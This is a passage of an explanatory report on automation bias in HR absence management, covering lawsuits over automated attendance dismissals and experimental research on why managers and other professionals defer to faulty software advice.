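More recent lawsuits allege that similar errors have continued at Amazon. In *Coddens v. Amazon.com Services*, filed in Indiana on 17 July 2026, a former process assistant manager alleges that the company approved his leave but did not apply it correctly to his attendance record. According to New England Biz Law Update's *Employee says FMLA leave-tracking errors led to termination* (2026), he began missing work in November 2025 to care for his seriously ill wife. In February Amazon approved two days of leave a month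 under the Family and Medical Leave Act, which it later raised to four. It also let him arrive up to two hours late when necessary.

Intermittent leave is harder to record than a continuous absence. One fit note can cover a single block of dates, but Coddens's leave came in separate days and late arrivals, and a person or program had to match each one to the approval. The approval also covered absences from the previous November, which the attendance system had already processed. Coddens alleges that Amazon corrected some dates but kept counting other protected time against him, which left him with a negative time balance.

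He says he repeatedly asked HR and management to correct the balance, and that an HR representative told him Amazon could not dismiss him while his leave case was open. An automated email then informed him that he had lost his job because of the negative balance. If his account is right, the HR representative knew the rule but had not made sure the software followed it.

Coddens appealed and asked an operations manager to review his leave paperwork and emails. According to HR Dive, he alleges that the manager did not look at the documents and decided the appeal based on a phone call with him. Amazon upheld the dismissal and told him he could apply for a lower-level job after three months. The company did not immediately respond to HR Dive's request for comment.

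If these allegations are true, the appeal manager had access to contrary evidence but did not examine it, which would fit the definition of automation bias. The manager might also have had other reasons for upholding the dismissal. No court has yet ruled on the facts.

Another former Amazon worker, Lashone Brown of Las Vegas, alleges that the company dismissed him while he was recovering from hernia surgery. He had two weeks of approved medical leave, according to Black Enterprise's *Amazon Warehouse Worker Fired While Recovering From On-The-Job Injuries, Lawsuit Says*, but the attendance system classified his absences as unexcused and "automatically terminated" him after five days. He claims that HR admitted the mistake but did not correct it. Amazon said it had not received the lawsuit and could not comment.

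Brown's lawyers argue that Amazon used the software's mistake as an opportunity to punish him for claiming compensation for a work injury. If a court accepts that argument, the mistake would explain why the dismissal began but not why the company let it stand, since a manager who knowingly leaves a wrong record uncorrected is not showing automation bias.

An employer can also take months to undo a dismissal. The pharmacy chain Walgreens dismissed a technician, Daniel Amos, in July 2024 for "no call, no show" absences, although he alleges he was on approved medical leave. In December the company withdrew the dismissal and called it an "administrative mistake", according to Legal Newsline's *Ex-worker accuses Walgreens of FMLA, ADA violations*. Amos claims it then refused to give him shifts and did not restore his previous pay and benefits. He argues that the real reason for his dismissal was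 discrimination. The article does not mention software or explain who made the mistake, so it does not show whether a manager deferred to a faulty record.

Sometimes the employer maintains that the record was correct. Amazon dismissed an employee, Cusick, for job abandonment in May 2022, and he suspected that its automated HR system had made an arbitrary decision. According to Fortune (2022), Amazon said that his approved leave had ended in late April and that he had not returned, even though staff had contacted him and extended the leave. If so, the no-show record was accurate, but an outsider would need the approved end date and the messages between Amazon and Cusick to know who was right.

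### When the software follows the employer's policy

Some disputes concern the attendance policy itself. A manager could not resolve them by checking the medical evidence and would need the authority to depart from the policy. Robert Gillard, a former Amazon warehouse worker, alleged that employees accrued attendance points for absences during approved medical leave and that he lost his job under this policy after returning from leave. He and Amazon filed notice of a settlement in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon, Employee Settle Bias Class Action Over Attendance Policy* (2026). A settlement does not establish whether the allegations were true.

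A proposed class action from November 2025 alleges more broadly that Amazon tracks attendance with an automated system and then threatens employees with discipline when they ask for legally protected accommodations, according to CBS News' *Amazon sued in class action lawsuit over workplace absence practices*. Amazon denies breaking disability law. A spokeswoman said in Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Attendance Policy Punishes Disability, Lawsuit Says* that a dedicated team reviews each request individually.

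### Ibrahim Diallo's dismissal

Managers can also disagree with a dismissal and still be unable to stop it. Ibrahim Diallo, a software developer in Los Angeles, described his own dismissal, which had nothing to do with sickness, in a 2018 blog post, *The Machine Fired Me*. His previous manager had been due to renew his contract in a new computer system, but the company laid that manager off and the renewal never happened. The system then processed Diallo as a leaver. It sent instructions to cancel his key card and computer access, and eventually to have security guards escort him from the building.

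Diallo's current manager and a director both wanted him to stay, but neither could stop the process. The company took about three weeks to find the cause and bring him back, and he wasn't paid for that time. He later left for another job.

Diallo's managers knew the system was wrong, so they did not defer to it. The people who cancelled his access and the guards who removed him followed its instructions, but they had little reason to doubt them and no authority over his contract. His managers needed a way to suspend the automated steps while they found out what had happened.

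## Why managers accept what the system says

A manager who has the fit note and the authority to stop a dismissal can still approve it because of a faulty record. Psychologists began studying this kind of deference to automated systems in the 1990s, using simulated flying tasks, and most of the evidence still comes from outside HR. That evidence helps explain why a manager might accept a wrong flag, but it can't show how often managers do.

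### The first experiments

The best-known early experiment is *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. The participants, who were not pilots, did a task that imitated flying. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) described them as 80 student volunteers. Skitka wrote in *Automation*, a final report to NASA, that they were undergraduates who took part for course credit.

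Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to watch four gauges and a map, and press a button when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned this group that the aid could make mistakes but said the gauges and map were always right, so anyone who noticed a conflict knew which to believe.

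Over eight simulated flights, the students faced 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter followed all six.

The finding on omission errors is stronger because both groups faced the same six events. Commission errors can't be compared this way, since students without the aid had no instructions to follow. The aid also helped overall, as students who had it handled about 89 of the 100 events correctly, against about 84 for those without it. Absence software could likewise improve managers' work overall while making them worse at catching its mistakes.

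Skitka reports that a parallel study with two-person crews of real pilots also found automation bias, so the bias isn't confined to students. But the error rates are a poor guide to HR, because a gauge stayed in the red zone for only ten seconds, while a manager usually has days to open a fit note.

### Effort and learned trust

A manager may be able to accept an alert with one click, but rejecting it can mean finding the note, comparing the dates, correcting the record and explaining the change to HR. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of this kind of extra work. The 2,784 participants checked AI-suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables in company reports. When they had to supply a correction for each error they flagged, they made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. Paying them for accuracy had no consistent effect.

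An absence system that requires a written reason to cancel an alert, but not to confirm one, gives managers an incentive to agree. The extra work may take only a few minutes per case, but only managers who object have to do it.

Managers also learn to trust a system that is usually right. A manager who has used the same software for three years may have seen it record thousands of shifts, holiday balances and sick days correctly. That gives them good reason to trust its records in general, even if many of its alerts are wrong.

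Greater accuracy can make a system's remaining errors harder to catch, because a manager who rarely finds mistakes has less reason to keep looking for them. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review in which Lyell and Coiera reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied.

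A manager's experience can also make the system seem more accurate than it is. A manager may accept a wrong flag, and the employee may leave without appealing, as many of the workers Amazon dismissed by mistake apparently did. Nobody then tells the manager about the error, so the case looks like another correct alert. A manager who never opens a fit note could go years without seeing evidence that the system makes mistakes.

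### Divided attention and anchoring

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a 2010 review of this research by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, explains overreliance largely in terms of attention. When several tasks compete, both experts and novices watch the automated one less closely. A manager trying to cover tomorrow's shifts while clearing 15 absence alerts is in a similar position.

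Even after opening the note, a manager who expects to see an expired certificate can look straight at "28 June" without realising that it contradicts the alert. Researchers have also found automation bias in people with only one task, possibly because the output was hard to check. Reducing a manager's workload might therefore help less if the fit note is hard to find or read.

The alert is often the first account of the absence that the manager sees, so it can cause anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information. A manager who reads "unauthorised absence" before speaking to the employee may treat a good explanation as an excuse.

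Researchers can measure how far advice moves a numerical judgement:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a manager expects an employee to return in four weeks, but a fitness-to-work system predicts eight. If the manager changes their estimate to six, the weight they gave the prediction is (6 − 4) ÷ (8 − 4) = 0.5. The weight is 0 if the manager ignores the prediction and 1 if they adopt it completely.

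Giving advice a high weight isn't necessarily a mistake. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stuck on Suggestions* that a weight of 0.5 is generally reasonable for independent, well-intentioned advice, although people give advice an average weight of only about 0.3. They cite a study of cancer risk in which GPs gave an AI system's assessment an average weight of about 0.54.

In one experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI system's estimate. The AI's estimate influenced their final answers almost as much as their own first estimate did, and its influence grew when time was short. Experts abandoned a correct first answer after wrong AI advice at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

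The 7% is in line with earlier medical research. In 2012 Kate Goddard and colleagues published a systematic review of automation bias, including studies of software that advises clinicians. Rosbach and colleagues report that the rate of such reversals in these studies ranged from 6% to 11%. They also cite a pooled estimate that wrong advice makes an incorrect clinical judgement 26% more likely. If clinicians would otherwise get 20 cases in 100 wrong, wrong advice would raise that to about 25.

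These clinicians mostly kept their correct answers, but they had formed an opinion before they saw the advice. A manager who begins with an alert has no earlier judgement to defend. Prison staff in Catalonia also start with the system's assessment when they use RisCanvi, which predicts whether inmates will reoffend, and then choose to validate or modify it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports that users agreed with the system 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of its positive predictions proved correct.

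The agreement rate alone does not show that staff deferred too much, because most inmates might have been correctly assessed as low-risk. To measure automation bias, an investigator would need to know how often staff accepted wrong assessments.

### Lost practice, shared responsibility and blame

Managers who once read every fit note would have learned the difference between the date a note was issued and the date its cover starts, and what an employer is expected to do with a "may be fit" note. If software extracts these details, a manager might read a note only when something has already gone wrong. The European Parliament made a similar point about AI in an opinion quoted in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025), warning that people who rely on automation miss chances to gain experience and refine their skills.

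The evidence for this cause is indirect. In the pathology experiment, experts with more professional experience relied less on the AI system, which suggests that practice protects people from over-reliance. But the researchers did not follow anyone whose skills declined after they began using software.

Adding a second person to monitor a system doesn't necessarily reduce errors. In a second experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. Both members of each pair were responsible for monitoring the system, but the co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to solve. The pairs made no fewer omission or commission errors than the students working alone. In the first experiment, students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring tended to make more errors of both kinds.

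An HR department can spread responsibility in the same way. The clerk assumes the manager will check the note before acting, and the manager assumes HR checked it before the alert went out. At appeal, a third person assumes both of them checked it. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the causes of automation bias are organisational as well as individual. Replacing one careless manager would not fix a process in which nobody is assigned to open the note.

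Overriding the system can also feel riskier than agreeing with it. A manager who cancels an alert makes a visible decision that they may have to defend if the employee really was absent without a valid reason. If the manager agrees and the alert is wrong, they can blame the software or the policy. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research in which people judged harmful inaction less harshly than equally harmful action. Dismissing someone is an action, but it may feel like inaction if the software has already drafted the letter and the manager only has to let the process continue.

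Fear of blame does not always make people follow a system's recommendation. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of staff who screened calls to a child welfare hotline using a risk score. The staff followed the score's recommendation less often when the score was wrong, even though an override needed a supervisor's approval.

### Whether people catch the worst errors

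*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) gives some reason to doubt that managers will let small mistakes pass but stop serious ones. In its experiment, participants, mostly students in Switzerland, predicted how US high school pupils had ranked in a maths test. Each participant saw a short profile of the pupil and a recommended answer from either a statistical model or another person. 184 participants could adjust the recommendation, and the other 108 had to submit it unchanged.

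Participants who could adjust the recommendations did so in 63% of cases. They adjusted recommendations with large errors less often than those with smaller errors (60% against 64%), and when they did, they changed them by less (an average of 9.6 percentiles against 11.3). Their final predictions were off by 18.0 percentiles on average, slightly worse than the 17.4 for participants who could not change the recommendations.

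The pattern was the same whether the advice came from the model or a person, so distrusting computers alone would not solve the problem. The gap between 60% and 64% is also small. More importantly, participants had no document that showed the true answer. A manager who can compare a fit note with a date on screen has a much easier task than someone guessing a stranger's test result. A manager reviewing a prediction of future absence faces a task closer to the participants'.

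Lee and colleagues found less deference in a real workplace. Admissions officers at a selective US university reviewed 19,545 applications, each with a score from 1 to 10 from one of two similarly accurate models, chosen at random. The models disagreed about more than 70% of applicants. Showing officers the more favourable score did not meaningfully increase an applicant's chance of admission.

The officers also had essays, recommendation letters and information about each applicant's background, and the score did not automatically advance or eliminate anyone. By contrast, an alert headed "unauthorised absence" already contains a conclusion, and it may start a disciplinary process. The admissions experiment could not show how well officers spotted errors, because there is no single correct answer about whom a university should admit, but it does show that professionals with plenty of other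 evidence can resist the influence of a score.

Other research on professionals is mixed. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that found none tested experts on tasks that suited their work. Five of the nine that found bias recruited people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, who had no stake in the decision. These workers may have shown bias because they had little incentive to check carefully. However, money alone may not be enough, since accuracy bonuses made no consistent difference in Beck and colleagues' experiment.

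Training might help too. Kahn and colleagues gave a target identification task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 members of the public in nine countries. Participants made an initial identification, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets relied on the algorithm more appropriately than the public did. They receive training in both AI and military decisions, but they also differ from the public in other ways, so training may not explain the result.

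According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, how strong automation bias is and how long it lasts appear to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are. HR managers are professionals with a stake in the outcome, which should make them less prone to it. But many handle long-term sickness only occasionally, and they may see the software's conclusion before any medical evidence. Hiring experiments resemble their work more closely than flight simulator experiments do, though recruiters judge applicants rather than check a record.

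### Why suspicion is not the same as accuracy

Distrusting software can also cause disasters. In 1988 the warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that identification. A manager who distrusts every flag will catch more wrong ones, but may also dismiss correct ones.

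*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to people who oversee AI. The theory separates sensitivity, which here means how well someone can detect errors, from response bias, which means how readily they report an error given the evidence they see. The usual measure of response bias is the criterion, the amount of evidence a person needs before objecting.

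For a manager reviewing absence alerts, the "signal" is a wrong flag. The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong flags that the manager rejects. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of correct flags that the manager rejects by mistake. The formulas are:

Sensitivity: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

Criterion: c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a proportion into a position on the normal distribution. For example, Z(0.5) is 0, Z(0.84) is about 1 and Z(0.16) is about −1. A higher d′ means the manager is better at telling wrong flags from correct ones, and a higher c means they need more evidence before they object.

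Suppose three managers each review 100 flags, of which 50 are wrong. Manager A usually trusts the system, and manager B is suspicious of it. Both decide using only the flag and what they remember of the employee. Manager C looks for the fit note before deciding.

| Manager | Wrong flags rejected | Correct flags rejected | Correct decisions | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 67 of 100 | 1 | 0.5 |
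| B | 42 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 67 of 100 | 1 | −0.5 |
| C | 42 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 84 of 100 | 2 | 0 |

Manager B catches 17 more wrong flags than manager A, but also rejects 17 more correct ones. They are equally accurate because B is no better at telling the two kinds of flag apart. Manager C makes more correct decisions by using better evidence. If only 10 of the 100 flags were wrong, A would make about 81 correct decisions at the same rates, and B about 53.

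The best criterion depends on the consequences of each mistake, so an employer might still prefer B to A. If rejecting a flag only means phoning the employee before taking action, B's extra false alarms lead to 17 phone calls. If it means cancelling the flag permanently, B overlooks 17 more employees who failed to send a note.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) found that recommendations can shift people's criterion, meaning how readily they answer yes, without changing their overall accuracy. The study asked 290 people in the UK to decide whether a set of 16 words had a particular theme. Some had no help, some received a recommendation from an AI system that was right 70% of the time, and others could explore the evidence without a recommendation.

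Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who received recommendations needed less evidence to decide that a theme was present. Those who explored the evidence without a recommendation needed about as much as people with no help. They averaged 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for people given only a recommendation. People with more knowledge of the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge did not affect how much evidence they needed.

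Here the "signal" was a theme, not an error by the AI system. The equivalent in HR would be a manager who needs less evidence to conclude that an employee broke the rules. An employer that measured only the manager's overall accuracy could miss this change, because the manager might make as many correct decisions as before but wrongly discipline more people.

Beck and colleagues' results complicate the example of managers A and B. Participants who were sceptical of AI detected more errors and were more accurate overall. Their scepticism may have led them to better evidence by making them look more carefully at the source tables. The researchers measured participants' existing attitudes and did not assign them at random, so the result does not show that telling managers to be suspicious would make them more accurate.

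The distinction also helps separate the causes of deference. Lost practice lowers sensitivity, because the manager gets worse at recognising a wrong date. Fear of blame raises the criterion, because the manager wants stronger evidence before objecting. Divided attention can lower sensitivity, because the manager misses clues. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists the ability to detect relevant cues among the preconditions for successful monitoring. If a manager has no information about the absence beyond the alert, wrong and correct flags look the same, so H equals F and d′ is zero, however suspicious the manager is.

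Some disagreements are about which standards to apply. Langer and colleagues point out that anyone looking for unfair outputs must first choose a standard of fairness. For an absence score, that includes deciding whether disability-related absences should count.

### When accepting the output makes sense

Checking can cost more than the errors it prevents, so accepting an output is sometimes reasonable. A simple rule is to check when:

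p × q × L > k

Here p is the chance that the flag is wrong, q is the chance that a check would reveal the error, L is the loss from acting on a wrong flag, and k is the cost of checking. The left side is the average loss that a check prevents.

Suppose a manager is deciding whether to dismiss someone. As an invented example, finding the employee's fit note takes ten minutes and costs £5, checking it reveals 90% of the system's errors, and a wrongful dismissal costs £20,000. Checking is then worthwhile if the chance that the system is wrong is above 5 ÷ (0.9 × 20,000), or about 1 in 3,600. Even an extremely accurate system is unlikely to have an error rate low enough to justify skipping the check. The £20,000 could easily be too low if it leaves out the employee's lost income and any damage to their health.

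At an earlier stage, the expected loss is smaller. If one in 50 uncorrected wrong flags eventually leads to a dismissal, L falls to £400, ignoring the harm done by warnings. Checking then makes sense if more than about 1 in 72 flags is wrong. Two thirds of the 150 flags in the earlier employer example were wrong, which is far above that threshold, so checking is clearly worthwhile. Checking all 150 would take 25 hours and cost £750.

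Checking may not be worthwhile when less is at stake. Suppose a manager uses the absence record to plan next week's shifts, and a mistake would cost £50 in overtime. Checking an entry is then worthwhile only if the chance of an error is above about 1 in 9. If 98% of entries are accurate, the manager should normally accept them.

The calculation assumes that the manager has a rough idea of the error rate, p. Years without complaints don't provide one, so a manager with only that record can't claim that the rate is too low to matter.

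Checking also has to produce better evidence than the system used. A fit note is better evidence of the dates it covers than the system's record, which only copies them. But a manager's hunch about when someone will recover may be worse than a statistical prediction, just as Sele and Chugunova's participants made predictions less accurate by adjusting them. Current medical advice is the useful check in that case. If an occupational health report costs £300 and would reveal 90% of errors, it is worth buying to avoid a £20,000 mistake when the chance of such a mistake is above 1 in 60.

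The strongest argument for reliance is that it can serve the manager's own interests. The manager spends ten minutes checking an alert, but if a wrong one is accepted, the employee loses the job and the employer pays any compensation. If the employer assesses managers on how quickly they clear alerts and nobody traces wrongful dismissals back to them, a manager loses almost nothing by accepting a wrong alert. Accepting every alert may then be rational for the manager, even though it is bad for everyone else.

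## What experiments on personnel decisions show

The closest evidence on HR decisions comes from recruitment. Researchers have given students, recruiters and HR staff faulty or biased advice about job applicants and recorded whether they followed it. The results conflict. Some participants followed the advice closely, and others mostly ignored it. None of these experiments tested decisions about absence, leave or fitness to work.

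### Wrong advice about applicants

Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, ran five online experiments with 1,403 people. Participants played a recruiter looking for a head of quality management at a car company. They compared 16 two-page CVs with a list of criteria and decided whether each applicant was suitable. Some worked without help, while the others saw the result of an earlier screening, which was right for three quarters of the CVs.

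One experiment used 242 HR employees, who had about three years' experience on average and 45 seconds for each CV. Without advice, they judged 68.2% of applicants correctly. Correct advice raised this slightly, to 71.4%, but wrong advice lowered it to 55.9%. Students showed the same pattern in the other four experiments:

| Participants | Correct with no advice | Correct after right advice | Correct after wrong advice |
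|---|---|---|---|
| 242 HR employees, 45 seconds per CV | 68.2% | 71.4% | 55.9% |
| 370 students, 45 seconds per CV | 68.2% | 72.7% | 57.6% |
| 328 students, 60 seconds per CV | 70.6% | 78.4% | 61.1% |
| 143 students, no time limit | 72.7% | 76.9% | 62.1% |
| 320 students, some with bar charts explaining the advice | 72.0% | 76.9% | 63.0% |

Wrong advice led HR employees to make mistakes they would have avoided working alone, but right advice was three times as common, so its benefits roughly offset those mistakes. Overall, HR employees who received advice did about as well as those who did not.

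Half of those who received advice in the HR experiment believed it came from a new colleague, and half believed it came from an AI system. The supposed source made no significant difference, so the HR employees may have been deferring to advice in general, as Sele and Chugunova's participants seemed to do when they predicted maths results.

Explanations did not help people spot wrong advice either. In two experiments, some students saw a heatmap highlighting the words the AI system had treated as important. In another, some saw coloured bars showing how far the applicant met each criterion. Students who saw the bars alongside wrong advice were more confident in their decisions than students who had no advice. An absence system could have a similar effect if it explained an alert with the words "medical cover ended on 8 June". If a clerk had typed the wrong date, the explanation would repeat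 the error while seeming to justify the alert.

### Warnings and reminders of responsibility

In *Check the box!*, Kupfer and colleagues (2023) tested whether instructions could make people check more carefully. Their 93 participants were mostly psychology students, and only ten had worked in HR. For each of two jobs, a dashboard rated ten applicants, and participants had ten minutes to choose the best five.

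The researchers planted three errors in each set of ratings. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement, and underrated a third applicant because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister". The opening screen did not show these errors, so participants had to click through to the applicants' details to find them, much as a manager has to open a fit note.

A control group received only basic instructions. A second group also read that similar systems made errors and that participants had to check all the relevant information. A third group read that European data protection law required them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain their reasoning afterwards.

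The warning about errors led people to check more but not to choose better. In the first task, people who received it opened an average of 15.2 pages of detailed information, compared with 8.3 in the control group. They chose 4.39 of the five best applicants, against 4.10 in the control group, but the difference was not significant. In the second task, the control group did slightly better. People who had received the warning still rated their own decisions more highly.

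Participants who were reminded of their responsibility reported feeling more responsible, but the reminder had no significant effect on checking or accuracy. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that people may improve when they have to answer for how they reach a decision rather than for its outcome. Adding "you are responsible for this decision" to every absence alert may therefore not lead managers to open the fit note.

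Across all the groups, people who looked at more of the applicants' details tended to choose better. Malin, Fleiß and colleagues, in *The application of AI in digital HRM*, also found that people who searched for less information made worse selections, and that neither reminders of responsibility nor explanations of the AI's shortcomings changed this. Kupfer worked on both papers, so they are not fully independent evidence. Checking may not fully account for the better choices, since conscientious people might both check more and judge applicants better.

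*Check the box!* cannot show whether the dashboard itself made decisions worse, because every participant used it. Participants averaged more than four correct choices out of five, which left little room for the warning to improve decisions, and a study of 93 people could easily miss a small benefit. The study is stronger evidence that a warning can increase checking than that warnings never improve decisions.

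### Biased recommendations

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the highest rates of agreement with a system. The researchers analysed the choices of 528 people in the United States, who picked three of five male applicants for interview. Four applicants were equally qualified; two were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth lacked the right qualifications, and the researchers discarded any choice that included him. Every remaining choice therefore favoured one group, with two men from that group and one from the other.

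For high-status jobs, participants with no AI advice favoured white applicants about 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when simulated AI recommendations always favoured white applicants, and fell to 9% when they always favoured the other group. With more moderate bias, based on tests of real language models, the rates were 75% and 25%. Participants followed the system in both directions, so their own prejudices cannot explain the result.

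People who rated the recommendations as poor still followed them in some cases. In this group, recommendations that always favoured the non-white applicants for high-status jobs cut participants' chance of favouring white applicants by about 45 percentage points. A manager who says they don't trust the absence system may therefore still be influenced by it.

However, the four applicants were equally qualified, so nothing in their CVs contradicted the recommendation. The 90% figure therefore doesn't show how often people accept advice that is demonstrably wrong. Using the recommendation to break a tie is reasonable for one vacancy, but doing so repeatedly leads to discrimination over many vacancies. In absence management, the closest equivalent is an attendance rule that counts disability-related absence. Each alert may be correct under the policy, and a manager who reviews cases one at a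 time may never notice the pattern.

Some participants took a test of unconscious associations between race and status before they saw the CVs. They chose applicants who went against racial stereotypes up to 13% more often, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) suggests that employers might include such tests in hiring training. It also quotes Aylin Caliskan, one of the researchers, who did not want to put all the responsibility on the people using AI.

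### Professionals who mostly ignored the system

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre got a very different result with professionals. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The HR professionals chose between two job applicants in each of 12 rounds. The applicants were real people who had already spent five minutes adding numbers, and the professionals earned more if the person they hired had done more sums correctly. The bankers chose whom to lend to.

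Some participants decided alone. Others received advice from an AI system that either ignored gender and nationality or used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told them which kind they had.

Neither the fair AI system nor the discriminatory one had much influence. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades higher than the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with about 50% if they had ignored the AI completely. Most participants would have earned more by always following it. They were no more likely to follow the fair system than the discriminatory one. The researchers concluded that participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, meaning that they tended to reject a system's advice even when it would help.

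The discriminatory system still changed whom participants chose, even though they rejected much of its advice. Participants deciding alone favoured women, while those using the system favoured men.

The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which difference explains the gap between 90% and 55%. The European participants were professionals with money at stake, and they had stated which kinds of applicants they preferred before they saw any advice. They also chose between people with different qualifications, which gave them reasons besides the advice to pick one. Wilson and colleagues' participants had no such differences to guide their choice among the four qualified applicants.

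In follow-up interviews about how they would handle AI advice at work, 13 volunteers from the European study put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and did not say they were willing to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. Managers with similar attitudes might correct a wrong date in an absence record but hesitate to question the attendance policy.

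### Recruiters at work

Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, offer more encouraging evidence about human review. They analysed 58,765 vacancies handled by recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, an AI system suggested 100 candidates. Recruiters could view or skip this list before searching the CV database themselves. The search results hid candidates' names, photos and gender.

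Kaya and Bogers measured gender balance by dividing the rate at which recruiters contacted women in the database by the rate for men. A ratio of 1 means equal rates, and a lower ratio means recruiters were less likely to contact women than men.

| How candidates were chosen | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
|---|---|
| The AI's top suggestions, with no human choice | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the suggestions | 0.813 |
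| Recruiters who checked the suggestions and then searched | 0.854 |

Recruiters who checked the list improved its gender balance, and their own later searches were even more balanced. But recruiters chose when to use the suggestions, partly based on the industry and how hard the job looked, so the difference between the ratios of 0.813 and 0.854 could reflect differences in the kinds of vacancy. The ratio also doesn't measure whether recruiters found the best candidates, only the balance between women and men.

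The way Jobindex organised the work may matter as much as the recruiters' judgement. The system suggested candidates, and the recruiters normally searched for more, rather than being given a decision to approve. An absence system would be closer to this arrangement if it prompted managers to look for the medical evidence before showing them a draft letter.

### Algorithm aversion and selective adherence

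People sometimes trust software too little. Lee and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people gave less weight to an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it make a mistake, even when it outperformed the human alternative. In other experiments, people without expert knowledge gave the same advice more weight when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a person. Cecil and colleagues found little sign of either tendency in their CV experiments.

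This kind of aversion depends on people noticing the errors. Wilson and colleagues cite a study by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach in which people relied less on biased hiring recommendations once they noticed the bias. A manager who has seen the absence system wrongly flag a colleague might check the next alert, or might start ignoring all alerts.

A very good system can also make experienced people less careful. Kaya and Bogers describe research by Dell'Acqua on recruiters "falling asleep at the wheel". More experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced recruiters when the AI was better. More accurate absence software may therefore improve decisions less than its error rate suggests.

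People can also accept advice only when it suits them, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) called selective adherence in their research on public-sector decisions. Gaudeul and colleagues cite this work among several studies in which people relied on AI more when it supported what they already believed. Their own participants also followed the discriminatory system more often when it shared their preferences. However, those preferences influenced participants' choices just as much when they had no AI, so the system did not increase their effect.

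Overrides can add bias or remove it, and Lee and colleagues cite an example of each. After a bail reform in Kentucky, judges departed from a recommended default to impose harsher conditions more often on Black defendants than on comparable white defendants. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screened child welfare calls used their judgement to narrow the gap between the rates at which Black and white children's cases went forward, from the 20% that the algorithm alone would have produced to 9%.

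An employer therefore learns little from the number of absence alerts that managers cancel. A manager might telephone a trusted employee about a missing fit note but send a warning letter to one considered unreliable. The number of cancelled alerts could seem reasonable even though nobody had opened the second employee's valid note.

### How much the admissions experiment can rule out

Lee and colleagues' study of university admissions is the strongest evidence against automatic deference, because admissions officers were making real decisions and the researchers randomly chose which of two models' scores the officers saw. The models gave different scores to 14,305 applicants. Showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

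The result does not rule out a modest effect, because the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.2 percentage points to a rise of about 1.1. The university admitted only about 4.2% of these applicants, so a rise of 1.1 percentage points would increase their chances of admission by roughly a quarter. In about 70% of the disagreements, the two scores were only one or two points apart on the ten-point scale. A manager cannot treat "authorised" and "unauthorised" as much the same, as an officer might reasonably treat a 6 and a 7.

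Every officer saw a score, so the experiment tested whether a different score changed the decision, not whether having a score did.

### Applying the results to absence decisions

Wrong advice made HR staff less accurate than they were on their own, and it is reasonable to expect that a wrong absence flag can do the same to a manager. Cecil and colleagues' HR employees followed 44% of wrong recommendations, but that does not mean managers will approve 44% of wrong flags. A direct test would give some managers absence files in which the alert contradicts the attached fit note, and others the same files without the alert.

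Real hiring decisions rarely have a single right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that automation bias is hard to prove when nobody can establish what an unbiased decision would have been. Cecil and colleagues and Kupfer and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing applicants who clearly did or did not meet the criteria. A real fit note offers a similar standard, because a manager can check whether it covers a given date, such as 9 June.

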